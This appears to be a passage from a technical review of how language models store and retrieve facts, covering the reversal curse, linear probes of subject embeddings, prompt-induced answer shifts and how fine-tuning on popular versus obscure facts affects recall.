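A further prediction is that lookups work in only one direction, since the term $e_a e_s^\top$ in an OV matrix turns "Parthenon" into "Greece" but not the reverse. Berglund and colleagues had reported that language models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A", which they called the reversal curse. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that one-way lookups partly explain it, though they describe their evidence as indirect. The MLP memory of Huang and colleagues can return a subject from an attribute and a relation, so it would not have this weakness if pretrained models contained it.

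### Reading attributes from the subject's vector

In the theory of Ravfogel and colleagues, a subject's embedding already contains all its attributes, and a linear map can extract each one. They collected 42 relations for 4,610 people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages, and looked for this structure in five pretrained models: Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4.

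For each relation and layer, they fitted a linear map, called a probe, from the vector at the subject to the output vector of the answer's first token. They then tested the probe on subjects it had not been fitted on, ranking every token in the vocabulary. These are the averages over the five models:

| Category | Mean reciprocal rank, embedding | Mean reciprocal rank, best layer | Right token ranked first, best layer |
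|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.44 | 0.69 | 63% |
| Companies | 0.39 | 0.58 | 52% |
| Buildings | 0.37 | 0.56 | 47% |
| Programming languages | 0.45 | 0.55 | 48% |
| Films | 0.29 | 0.44 | 38% |

(The reciprocal rank is 1 if the right token comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on.)

A random guess would be right about once in 100,000 tries. Always naming the most common answer is a stronger baseline, and Ravfogel and colleagues report results for it on T-REx, a dataset that links Wikipedia text to a database of facts. They added this test because a language model had compiled their own data. The test included only facts that the model itself could recall. In three models, probes ranked the right token first for 53 to 55% of these facts, compared with 14 to 18% for the most common answer. The probes' accuracy varied widely by relation. In the two Llama models, it was about 85% for languages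 spoken but only 30 to 35% for place of birth.

The facts are therefore partly readable, but mostly not from the embedding alone. Scores rose through the middle layers and then levelled off, which fits the view that early layers enrich the subject's vector. Ravfogel and colleagues put the best layer at roughly 50 to 80% of the network's depth, but in their full results it fell in that range for only four of the 25 combinations of model and category, and it was the last layer in 11. On T-REx, the overall score peaked at about 75% of the depth in all three models. The curves are nearly flat near the top, so the exact position of the peak probably means little.

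Both this study and that of Choe and colleagues include Qwen2.5-0.5B. Its last layer scored best in all five categories, so the probes give no sign that early attention completes the retrieval. They don't rule it out either, because later layers could raise the score just by converting facts into the form of output vectors.

Some of what the probes read may be inferred from the name rather than stored as a fact. The surname "Papadopoulos" suggests Greece and the Greek language even if the model has never encountered the person. Chughtai and colleagues avoided relations such as gender for this reason, since "Michael" by itself suggests a man. Comparing the probes with the most common answer does not control for this, but testing them on invented people with realistic names would. The score at the embedding roughly shows how much the tokens reveal by themselves. Even the rise from 0.44 to 0.69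 for people could come partly from later layers combining first names and surnames.

Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. A probe can show that a vector contains an attribute, but not that the model uses that attribute to answer. They did not repeat their small-network interventions in the pretrained models.

Ravfogel and colleagues also tested how well the stacked embedding works when names have several tokens. They trained a one-layer transformer with about 7.3 million parameters on some 184,000 sentences about the same subjects, until it had memorized 99.4% of a test sample. Every word was its own token, so many names had several. A probe that read the average embedding of a name's tokens ranked the right token first 71% of the time, compared with over 97% in a similar experiment with one token per name. A single embedding can hold a person's attributes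 almost perfectly, but the average of several shared embeddings is less accurate because every John in the data shares the embedding for "John".

In this small model, the score fell from 71% to 52% after the transformer layer, whereas in the pretrained models it rose with depth. Ravfogel and colleagues attribute the fall to the training objective. At the subject, the model is trained to predict the next word of the sentence, which does not specifically require the layer's output to preserve the attributes. In a deep model, later layers at the end of the prompt can still use the subject's vector, so adding attributes to it in earlier layers can improve the prediction there.

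### Answers that shift with the context

In the constructions for factual recall, the heads ignore noise words, but pretrained models don't always do so. *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-2 correctly places the Eiffel Tower in Paris, but answers "Chicago" if the prompt first states that the tower is not in Chicago.

They tested this on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 prompts that each come with a true and a false answer. They put the sentence "Do not think of Guam" before each prompt up to five times, replacing "Guam" with the false answer. In GPT-2, Gemma and LLaMA-2-7B, the false answer overtook the true one more often as they repeated the sentence more times. Repeating the true answer in the same way had the opposite effect. True statements, such as that a person cannot speak a certain language, also misled the models.

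Copying could explain much of this, since the false answer is in the prompt. But for questions about languages, naming the country was enough to make its language more likely, as with "France" and "French", so at least part of the effect comes from associations between words.

Jiang and colleagues explain the effect with a one-layer attention model in which every token has $m$ yes-or-no features, and each combination of features belongs to exactly one token. The context consists of tokens similar to the answer, but never contains the answer itself. They construct a value matrix

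$$W_V = \sum_t e_t \Big(\sum_{t' \in N(t)} e_{t'}\Big)^\top,$$

where $N(t)$ is the set of tokens that differ from $t$ in one feature. Attention is uniform, so every context token in effect casts one vote for each of its neighbors.

Suppose there are three features and the context contains 111, 001 and 010. All three are neighbors of 011, so it gets three votes, while 000, 101 and 110 get two each. If we then add 000 twice and 110 and 101 once each, 100 wins with four votes because all of these are its neighbors, even though 011 still has its three votes.

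Jiang and colleagues prove that, without noise in the context, their constructed model's error rate goes to zero as the context gets longer. Trained one-layer models learned something similar, since replacing their value matrices with the constructed one did not greatly reduce accuracy. When the researchers gradually mixed in tokens from the context of another answer, the trained model switched to that answer.

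The large-model experiment shows that the prompt affects the answer, because the researchers changed nothing else, but it doesn't show what happens inside the model. The theory also leaves out much of factual recall, because it has no subjects or relations, only tokens that are more or less similar to the answer. Like the additive construction, it sums a separate contribution from every token, but the two differ in which tokens count. In the construction of Vasudeva and colleagues, putting the word "Chicago" in front of the prompt would add nothing to the score of "Chicago" before fine-tuning on lists, and would raise the scores of all cities equally afterward.

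Depth should help here, because earlier layers can combine "not" with "Chicago" before a later head attends to either word. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma did respond to "not" to some extent, and misleading LLaMA-2-7B took a more elaborate prompt. Both models are small by 2026 standards. Jiang and colleagues suspected that larger models have the same weakness but are harder to exploit, though they did not test any.

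### Fine-tuning on famous and obscure facts

The constructions store every fact equally well, but real text mentions some companies, such as Chrysler, far more often than most. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) studies how this imbalance affects a model that first learns facts from text and then learns to answer questions about them.

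Ghosal and colleagues analyze a single attention head with one-hot embeddings. Each pretraining sequence consists of a subject token, a relation token and then the attribute. In fine-tuning, a new prompt token $p$ replaces the relation token, so the model has to rely on what it has stored about the subject. They call the strength of the stored association between subject $s$ and attribute $a$ the fact's salience. It equals $e_a^\top W_V e_s$, the entry for $s$ and $a$ in the value matrix. They prove that, under certain conditions, salience grows at least in proportion to how often the fact appears in pretraining.

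The head divides its attention between the subject and the prompt token. Suppose the prompt token for "country" favors "USA" over "Greece" by 1 point, because "USA" is a common answer, and "Parthenon" adds nothing to "USA". If the salience of "Greece" is 4, the model answers correctly as long as more than 20% of its attention is on "Parthenon". If the salience is 1, it needs more than 50%. A small shift of attention away from subjects therefore impairs recall of obscure facts first, even though the weights still contain them.

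Fine-tuning can cause such a shift. Write $f$ for the vector of probabilities the model gives to each token. The quantity

$$g_z = (e_a - f)^\top W_V e_z$$

measures how much more attention to token $z$ would help the right answer. One gradient step on a question changes the KQ matrix in proportion to

$$(g_s - g_p)\,(e_s - e_p)\,e_p^\top .$$

Attention moves to the subject when the fact is well stored, because $g_s$ is larger, and to the prompt token when the fact is poorly stored, because guessing a common answer helps more. The term containing $e_p e_p^\top$ affects every question with the same prompt token, so training on obscure people also reduces the model's attention to famous ones.

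In a simulation where fact frequencies were very uneven, fine-tuning on the most common facts gave about 10% better accuracy than fine-tuning on the least common, although the pretrained model could recall all of them in the original format. The gap shrank with longer pretraining and largely closed when the frequencies were more even. A model in which all facts are equally common would therefore miss most of the effect.

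To test this in large models, Ghosal and colleagues used questions about countries, sports and occupations. They fine-tuned only on questions with the most common answers, "USA", "soccer" and "actor", and split these into a popular half and an obscure half by how often people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page. Both halves had the same relations and answers. The test questions all had other answers, so a model that had only learned to guess the common answers would get them wrong. Accuracy was 44.5% after fine-tuning on the popular half, 37.4% after fine-tuning on the obscure half, and 20.1% without fine-tuning.

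The two versions did about equally well on the most popular fifth of the test questions. They differed more on less popular questions, as the theory predicts, because a model can still recall well-stored facts with less attention. On history questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, Llama-7B scored 61.4% after fine-tuning on the better-known half and 55.6% after fine-tuning on the other half. Fine-tuning on all the questions gave 58.8%, so adding the lesser-known half to the better-known half lowered the score.

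This is good causal evidence that the choice of fine-tuning facts affects recall, because the controlled experiment varied little else. The evidence for the mechanism is correlational. Llama-7B attended more to the subject after training on the popular half, but Ghosal and colleagues did not alter the attention to see whether accuracy would change too. One could impose the better model's attention patterns on the worse one, much as Zucchet and colleagues did with small models. This might not be enough in a deep network, because the subject's vector could also have changed before it reached the later heads.
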